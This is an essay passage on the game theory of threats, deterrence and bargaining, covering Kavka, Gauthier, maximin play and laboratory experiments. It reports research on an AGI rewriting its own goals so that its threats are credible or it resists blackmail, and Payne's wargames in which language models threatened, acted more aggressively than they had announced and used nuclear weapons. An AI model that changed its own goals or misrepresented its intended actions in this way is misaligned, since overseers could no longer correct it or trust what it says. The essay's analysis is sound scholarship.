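Gregory Kavka had concluded in 1978 that it could be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, and still be wrong to retaliate if the attack came anyway. David Lewis took Kavka's side in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Both disagreed with Gauthier about step 3, the premise that an act can inherit its rationality from the intention behind it. Lewis argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and that we should judge each on its own merits. Dworkin sided with Gauthier in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), arguing that if making the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

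Lewis's position is consistent, but it leaves the extortionist with a practical problem. If he knows he will be rational tomorrow, he expects to walk away, and he can hardly intend to do what he expects not to do. Similarly, on Kavka's view, a good person can't form the intention, so in some situations only a corrupt person can do the right thing. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* rejects this result and defends the principle that intending a wrong act is always wrong.

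Lewis also considered the objection that, to give yourself an intention, you might have to give yourself a desire to carry it out. Carrying it out would then be rational because it satisfied that desire. He answered that carrying out the intention is rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashes with everything else you want.

He also thought the paradox rarely arises. It arises only if bluffing wouldn't work, no machine could retaliate automatically, and retaliation would serve no purpose such as protecting a reputation. He called the paradox "completely bogus" as a description of American nuclear policy. In the shop, a deposit of more than 10 would remove the paradox.

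### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

Kavka also invented the *toxin puzzle*. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin, so Kavka thought drinking it couldn't be rational. Gauthier disagreed in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He thought you should compare drinking the toxin with what would have happened if you had never formed the intention. Being a million dollars richer and ill for a day is better than neither, so he concluded that you should drink it.

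Most threats fail the same test. When a promise to return a favour comes due, the promiser has usually received the favour already, so he is still better off than if he had never promised. But a threat is due to be carried out only after it has failed. The extortionist would be at −10 after an attack, compared with 0 if he had never threatened anyone. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence, at least for single threats.

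He noticed that the test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose two farmers could help each other with the harvest. If each works alone, the first gets 5 and the second gets 9. If they help each other, the first has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. He expects 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But by the test, he should break the promise if he is unlucky. The second farmer must help before he does, and she gets 10 if he helps her in return and 0 if he doesn't. An 80 per cent chance of 10 is worth only 8 to her, so she declines.

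Gauthier partly solved this problem by applying his test to policies. A firm might retaliate against every competitor that cuts its prices. Retaliating in one case may be a loss, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If an extortionist threatens ten shopkeepers, collects 45 from each of eight and loses 10 on each of two attacks, he is 340 ahead. On this view he should carry out both attacks. A critic like Lewis could reply that the extortionist would be 20 better off if he kept the payments and spared the other two shops. The test also makes identical attacks rational or irrational depending on how many other people the extortionist has threatened.

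MacIntosh (2013) argued that neither version of Gauthier's theory makes such intentions rational. He proposed that a threatener should first revise his aims so that carrying out the threat would advance them. The extortionist could do this by raising his spite weight, β, above 0.1. At a β of 0.15, for example, an attack is worth 5 to him instead of −10, but he would then also want to attack shopkeepers who had paid. A more precise change would be to care about keeping his word, which would give him reason both to carry out the threat and to spare those who paid.

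Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own goals for this purpose. They note that others would have to be able to observe the change and might worry that the system would later reverse it. A threatener who revises his aims avoids the dispute over step 3 because he now wants to attack, although the attack is still a loss by his original standards.

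### Refusing as a policy

If extortionists know that a shopkeeper will refuse no matter what they have committed themselves to, they lose 10 and gain nothing by threatening her. So they should leave her alone.

Her policy also meets all four conditions for a threat, with the roles reversed. She wants the extortionist to stay away, while he would rather collect 45. He would also rather stay away than attack and lose 10. If he commits himself anyway, she would rather pay 45 than lose 100, so she doesn't want to carry out her policy either.

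The dispute between Gauthier and Lewis therefore applies to her too. By Gauthier's test, she shouldn't refuse if this is the only demand she will face, because refusing makes her lose 100 instead of 45. But if her policy has already prevented two demands of 45, she has lost 100 instead of 135, and refusing passes the test.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could make itself a poor target by visibly changing its goals so that it would hate to give in. This would also protect it from *Pascal's mugging*, in which somebody threatens an astronomically large harm but almost certainly can't inflict it. A target who compares expected losses should pay even if the chance of the harm is one in a trillion, provided the harm is more than a trillion times as bad as losing the payment, so anyone could exploit her by threatening a large enough harm.

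### Giving in some of the time

A target who always refuses does badly when the other player has made an honest mistake or has a different idea of what is fair. The target can avoid some of this loss by giving in with a limited probability. In an ultimatum game over $10, for example, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposer's offer. Suppose the responder considers an equal split fair. If the proposer keeps $6, she can accept with a probability just under 5/6. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an equal split.

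| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A responder who always rejected these proposals would get nothing from any of them. The rule works less well if the players can keep haggling. If she always accepts an equal split after rejecting a worse one, a proposer who opens by asking for $9 gets about $7.22 on average. To prevent this, she must either reject every unfair opening offer or sometimes reject a fair second one. Rejecting fair second offers would lose her some good deals with people who changed their offer because they had learned something new.

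In extortion, the threatener gains t if she pays and loses c if he has to attack. If she pays with probability q, threatening her is unprofitable when

qt < (1 − q)c, or q < c/(t + c).

With a demand of 45 and a cost of 10, q must be below 10/55, or about 18 per cent. This is only slightly better for her than always refusing, since she loses about 90 on average instead of 100 if an extortionist commits himself to attacking her anyway.

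At the single-lane bridge, the same approach requires far fewer refusals. A driver who insists on going gets 10 if the other gives way and −90 if they collide, compared with 5 if they toss a coin. The other driver can give way almost 95 per cent of the time and still make insisting unprofitable. Although a target facing a single threat can ignore the threatener's payoffs, a target choosing a *policy* needs to know how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. The more it would hurt him, the more often she can give in without making threats profitable.

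### How opposition limits the policy

Spite makes an attack less costly to the extortionist, so the shopkeeper can't give in as often. In the model of extortion between spiteful players, where an attack harms her by h = 100, threatening her is unprofitable only if

q < (c − βh) / [(1 + β)t + c − βh].

| β | Value of attacking, to him | Highest probability of paying that deters him |
|---|---|---|
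| −0.05 | −15 | 0.26 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | −5 | 0.096 |
| 0.09 | −1 | 0.02 |
| above 0.1 | positive | none |

Above 0.1, he would rather attack than stay away, so refusal doesn't deter him even when it is certain. A policy of refusal is a kind of threat, and it fails here because he wants the punishment.

If he can bind himself to stop once she has paid, she may still be able to keep the price down by refusing. When β is 0.5, a payment of 45 is worth 67.5 to him, a payment of 60 is worth 90, and an attack is worth 40. If she accepts a demand for 60 less than 55 per cent of the time, he does better to ask for 45.

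### Telling leverage from hostility

A target therefore needs to know whether someone threatens harm only to influence her or would inflict it anyway. A bank that repossesses houses after missed payments does so to recover its money, so a borrower who ignores its letters on principle will lose his house. One test is whether the person would still cause the harm if he knew it couldn't influence anybody. An extortionist who attacks people he has never contacted, or people who have already paid, is probably hostile.

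The shopkeeper may have to choose a policy without knowing which kind of person she will meet. Suppose hostile people will attack unless she pays them 45, while would-be extortionists will demand 45 only if they expect to get it. If she always pays, she loses 45 to either kind. If she pays just under 18 per cent of the time, the would-be extortionists leave her alone, but she loses about 90 on average to each hostile person. The second policy is better only if hostile people are less common than would-be extortionists.

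If she pays only hostile people, extortionists have a reason to appear or become hostile. She could refuse to pay anyone who became hostile to get paid, but she would need to know that person's history. Miller and colleagues add that blackmail is hard to define. A player who won't settle for less than $80 when dividing $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 does not. A system that changed its goals so that it never gave in to blackmail might no longer be able to buy off an enemy when it needed to.

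They also describe a way to exploit hostility. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible could visibly change its goals so that it hated green ones. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would serve its original goal.

### The symmetry objection

A refusal policy works only if extortionists take it into account. An extortionist could commit himself to making a threat, and to attacking if his target refuses, without finding out her policy. If she knows this, refusing no longer protects her, and she does better to pay. Each player would like to fix a plan that the other has to adjust to.

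| | Shopkeeper adjusts to him | Shopkeeper always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist never adjusts | 45, −45 | −10, −100 |
| Extortionist adjusts to her | depends on who settles first | 0, 0 |

If neither player adjusts, their commitments are incompatible and the threatener wrecks the shop. Gauthier's defence of policies doesn't help here, because each player's policy might pass his test.

One reply is that a target should ignore when the threatener committed himself and how rigid he has become. Someone who turns himself into a machine that can't negotiate but still collects the payments is as much an extortionist as before. If targets always reason this way, he gains nothing by becoming rigid. This seems right as advice to targets, but it doesn't break the symmetry between them and extortionists, who can ignore a target's rigidity for the same reason.

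Another reply is that targets can help each other. Every shopkeeper who refuses benefits the others by making extortion less profitable, so they have reason to agree on a common policy. But the stakes in this example favour the extortionist. If he would get 0 by adjusting, he should hold firm as long as the chance that she always refuses is below 82 per cent. Even if she would always lose 45 by adjusting, she should hold firm only if the chance that he never adjusts is below 45 per cent.

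When neither side adjusts, giving in some of the time reduces the damage much more in some cases than in others. Two drivers who do this at the bridge would collide only about one time in twenty, but the extortionist in the shop would still attack more than four times in five. The objection is therefore most serious when an attack does little harm to the threatener.

### Treating every opponent as completely opposed

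A player could avoid these questions by assuming that every opponent is completely hostile and using a *maximin* strategy, one that guarantees her security level. She would need to know only her own payoffs. The shopkeeper would refuse, because her worst outcome is −145 if she pays and −100 if she refuses. An extortionist who knows how she chooses will therefore leave her alone.

But if he can bind himself not to attack once she has paid, her worst outcome after paying is −45, and by the same rule she should pay. At the bridge, a driver who follows the rule waits, so anyone who insists on going can easily take advantage of her. Assuming complete opposition can therefore make a player either very firm or very easy to exploit.

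Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, asked how maximin players fare in games where both sides can gain. They compared them with players who use Nash equilibrium strategies. In one of their games, the usual expectation that maximin does worse turns out to be wrong. Both players have the same three options and face the same payoffs, so the table lists only what a player gets from her own choice:

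| Her choice | Other player chooses x | Other player chooses y | Other player chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If the players don't randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to choose y, which gives each 5. The maximin choice is z, because it never gives a player less than 4. Two players who both choose z get 6 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 4 and the other gets 3. Even an opponent who knows that the maximin player will choose z, and replies with x, gets 7 while the maximin player gets 8.

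Maximin can also limit an arms race. In another of their examples, two players each divide resources R between weapons and production, then split their total output in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each spends half of R on weapons and ends up with 0.5R. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who spends everything on weapons. Such an opponent would leave less to fight over, so the best response is to spend only about 0.41R on weapons. If both players do this, each ends up with about 0.59R. But a player gains from this caution only if the opponent is cautious too. A player who does it alone gets about 0.49R, while an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium gets 0.59R.

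Maximin does worse when players need to trust each other. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets only 1. Hunting hares is safer, so two maximin players do that and get 2 each. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, so other hunters could end up there if they expect the worst of each other, but maximin players would hunt hares even if each expected the other to hunt the stag.

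The results for competing firms depend on how bad the worst case is. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. A maximin firm assumes its rival will produce as much as it can. If each has a capacity of 6, two maximin firms produce 3 units each and earn 18 each, because producing less keeps the price up. If each has a capacity of 10, they produce 1 unit each and earn 10 each, and at a capacity of 12 they produce nothing.

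Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that when each player has only two actions, two maximin players can't both do better than in every equilibrium. They can if at least one player has a third action. To see how often this happens, they examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each player has three actions and ranks the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In that group, maximin and equilibrium play led to the same outcome in 73 per cent of games. Both players did better with maximin in 4 per cent and better in equilibrium in 23 per cent. The researchers conclude that neither rule is always better.

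Maximin looks better when a game has several equilibria and the players can't tell which one to expect. In one example, maximin guarantees each player 2, while players who choose at random between two equilibria get 1.75 on average, because half the time their choices don't match and both get nothing.

Outside zero-sum games, protecting one's own payoff and limiting the opponent's can require different strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven showed that if both players try to limit each other's payoffs, neither gets more than they would in even their worst Nash equilibrium.

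## What experiments show about threats

In theory, if the target believes a threat, nothing is destroyed, because she gives in and the threatener never has to act. Players in the laboratory have done much worse. In a game that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss introduced in 1960, two players each ran a trucking company and earned more the sooner their trucks arrived. The shortest route included a stretch with room for only one truck, so they did best by taking turns. In some games, one or both players also controlled a gate that could block the other's way.

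*The Face of Bargaining* reports that in early experiments of this kind, only players with no threat available maximised their payoffs. Agreement was somewhat harder to reach when one player had a threat, and hardest when both did. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) adds that a player with the only gate did better than the other player, but both did better than players who each had one. So the player without a gate would have been worse off, on average, with one too.

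This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which extra options never hurt a player, such as Kalai and Kalai's conditions for the coco value, although they meant those conditions as a standard for arbitrators, not a prediction. It fits better with Slantchev's crisis, in which both states did worse once each could commit itself irreversibly. But Slantchev's states did worse because they couldn't take their commitments back, whereas a trucker could reopen the gate.

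The design may explain part of the result. PsyBlog notes that the players couldn't talk, so a player could close the gate but couldn't say, "Let me through first or I'll close it." The other player suffered the harm without hearing the demand, so the experiment tested the power to hurt more than it tested threats in Schelling's sense. But talking may not have been enough to solve the problem. The experiments in *The Face of Bargaining* allowed communication in some games and required it in others, and still only players without threats maximised their payoffs.

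In some later bargaining experiments, threats made both sides worse off, while in others players used threats to signal what they wanted and reached better outcomes. Promises also had mixed results, because some players used them to build trust and others to deceive.

The trucking game is also a poor guide to how almost completely opposed players behave. Both truckers lost money whenever they blocked each other, so they had a large common interest in avoiding delay. They were like the drivers at the single-lane bridge, except that they risked a long wait instead of a collision.

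### How far disagreement payoffs move a bargain

Nash's theory predicts more precisely how disagreement payoffs affect bargaining power. Because the players split the gain from an agreement equally, raising a player's disagreement payoff by 10 should earn him 5 more, and so should lowering the other player's by 10.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects bargain with different opponents. The experimenters drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random each time, and both players knew these payoffs and the sum they were dividing. In one version, each player made a single demand, as in Nash's model. In the other, they bargained without a fixed procedure.

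In both versions, subjects responded only about half as much as the theory predicted to changes in either player's disagreement payoff, so an advantage that should have been worth 5 was worth about 2.5. Subjects still underreacted in late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference, so inexperience and small sums probably don't fully explain the result.

Anbarci and Feltovich proved that standard models in which players maximise expected utility can't explain the result, even if the players dislike risk. A model in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain the main findings.

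The form of that concern matters. In the shop example, Nash's payment stayed at 45 when both players had the same spite weight, and it also stays at 45 when they have equal sympathy. So neither would make people respond half as much under Nash's rule. An attachment to equal shares might, because it would move every agreement towards an even split.

But an even split isn't always reasonable. Suppose two players are dividing 100 and would get 60 and 10 if they failed to agree. Nash's rule gives the first player 75, his own 60 plus half the gain of 30. An even split would give him 50, less than he could get without an agreement. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, included cases like this about a quarter of the time. They also had players earn their disagreement payoffs instead of receiving them by chance, which might have made players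 more willing to use them as leverage. Players still responded too little to their bargaining position.

Researchers draw different conclusions about people's motives from such results. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) describe one camp that thinks bargaining experiments broadly support game theory and another that thinks social preferences fit the data better.

If people responded to threats in the same muted way, the extortionist's 45 would shrink to about 22.5. He would still lose 10 whenever bargaining failed and he had to attack, so committing himself would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 69 per cent, rather than 82. He would also still need an attack that hurt the shopkeeper more than it hurt him, because the effects of both players' losses on the payment would shrink by the same proportion.

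Whether people would respond this way is uncertain. Nobody in these experiments chose to make anyone else's disagreement payoff worse, so the experiments tested how people divide a sum once the disagreement point is fixed, not how they choose threats in the first stage of Nash's model. A shopkeeper may resent an extortionist but not a random draw. Levine's finding that people become more spiteful towards those they think are spiteful suggests the difference could be large.

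### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne used language models to study threats on a larger scale. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, could add a conditional threat, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and didn't have to do what they had announced.

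The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent).

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The 208 cases don't establish this, because they include opponents who changed nothing. The 27 per cent de-escalation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe, a category that includes alerts and demonstrations as well as attacks. After actual nuclear use, the rate was lower, at either 18 or 14 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

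A model counted as de-escalating if it switched from a nuclear threat to a conventional offensive, even if the threatener had demanded that it withdraw, so de-escalation doesn't necessarily mean compliance. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

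### Why the simulated threats may have failed

Under the rules, the models had little reason to yield. Territory was zero-sum, and the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A model that pulled back while its opponent did not would therefore lose territory. A model that carried out a threat to escalate would often gain territory, so the threat was what Schelling calls a warning. Two players who cared only about territory would have completely opposed preferences, and the theory implies that neither could gain by threatening the other.

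The simulation included some shared harm. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and if both launched an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction. But Payne reports that every game produced a winner, and a side that launched such an attack alone could win. Real nuclear powers have much more to lose together. Territory may also not have been the models' only goal, since GPT-5.2 repeatedly described avoiding nuclear war as one of its aims. The results are therefore consistent with the claim about complete opposition, but they don't test it.

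The game also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any nuclear-level action a model took with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were replacements for less severe actions it had chosen. This mechanism resembles Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, except that those threats depend on a danger both players fear. In this game, an accident could win territory for the side that had it.

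The instructions discouraged concessions too. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. A model that refused to concede may just have been playing its assigned role.

### Credibility and restraint

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and often didn't follow them with action to match. Claude made only 34, and Payne found that its actions matched its words more closely. Opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's, although Claude's should have worked better if a reputation for honesty makes threats more effective, as Sartori argues. But Claude's figure represents only about ten successes, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

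Claude was less reliable about restraint. Its mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions in the middle range of the scale, which included threats of nuclear attack, were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent therefore had good reason to doubt that Claude would stop where it said it would. That doubt weakens a threat, because every threat includes a promise to hold back if the opponent complies.

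Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When two copies of Claude played each other, both rated the other highly credible, and the game ended in a knockout on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, the lowest nuclear level. Each pair played only one game, so the contrast may be due more to differences between the models than to credibility.

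Deadlines seemed to matter more. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one. In one game with a deadline, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, used a nuclear weapon and won. A player about to lose everything has little to protect by holding back, and restraint on the last turn brings no later reward. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change.

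Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence and that newer models may behave differently. The results also do not show how people would respond. In an earlier wargame that Payne describes, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

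Payne also mentions Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments with people, which suggest that nuclear threats may be more believable if an automated system backs them, because humans then have less control. This supports Schelling's suggestion that a threatener could hand the decision to someone, or something, that won't back down.

### Testing the degree of opposition

The experiments give direct evidence that the power to hurt can make both players worse off, and that bargains respond to disagreement payoffs less than Nash's theory predicts. But none of them changed how opposed the players' preferences were while keeping their options the same. The trucking game varied who had a gate, Anbarci and Feltovich varied what players got without a deal, and Payne's scenarios differed in several ways at once.

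Two studies discussed earlier come closer. Malouf and Roth tested Axelrod's index of conflict only as a predictor of how bargaining goes. Noukhovitch and colleagues directly varied how opposed neural networks' interests were, but measured communication instead of threats. Neither study tested whether threats become useless when preferences are completely opposed, whether the gain from a threat shrinks steadily as preferences approach that point, or whether threats turn into warnings as opposition increases.

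An experimenter could test all three by having people play the shop game for points and then paying each player their own points minus β times the other's. The difficulty is that people bring their own preferences with them. If a player values her own payment minus w times the other player's, her spite weight in points is not β but

(β + w) / (1 + βw).

The table applies this formula to two of the types of people that Levine estimated.

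| β in the payment rule | Mildly spiteful player (w = 0.22) | Altruistic player (w = −0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When β is 1, the payments are zero-sum and both types are completely opposed to their opponents, so the claim that threats are useless in pure conflict should be fairly easy to test. When β is below 1, two people with the same payment rule can have quite different preferences. At a β of 0.5, the altruistic player would want to attack the shop for its own sake only if the attack harmed the shopkeeper more than four times as much as it cost the attacker, while the mildly spiteful player would want to if it harmed the shopkeeper just over 1.5 times as much. To study near-opposition, an experimenter would first have to estimate how spiteful each player was, perhaps from their choices in an ultimatum game.
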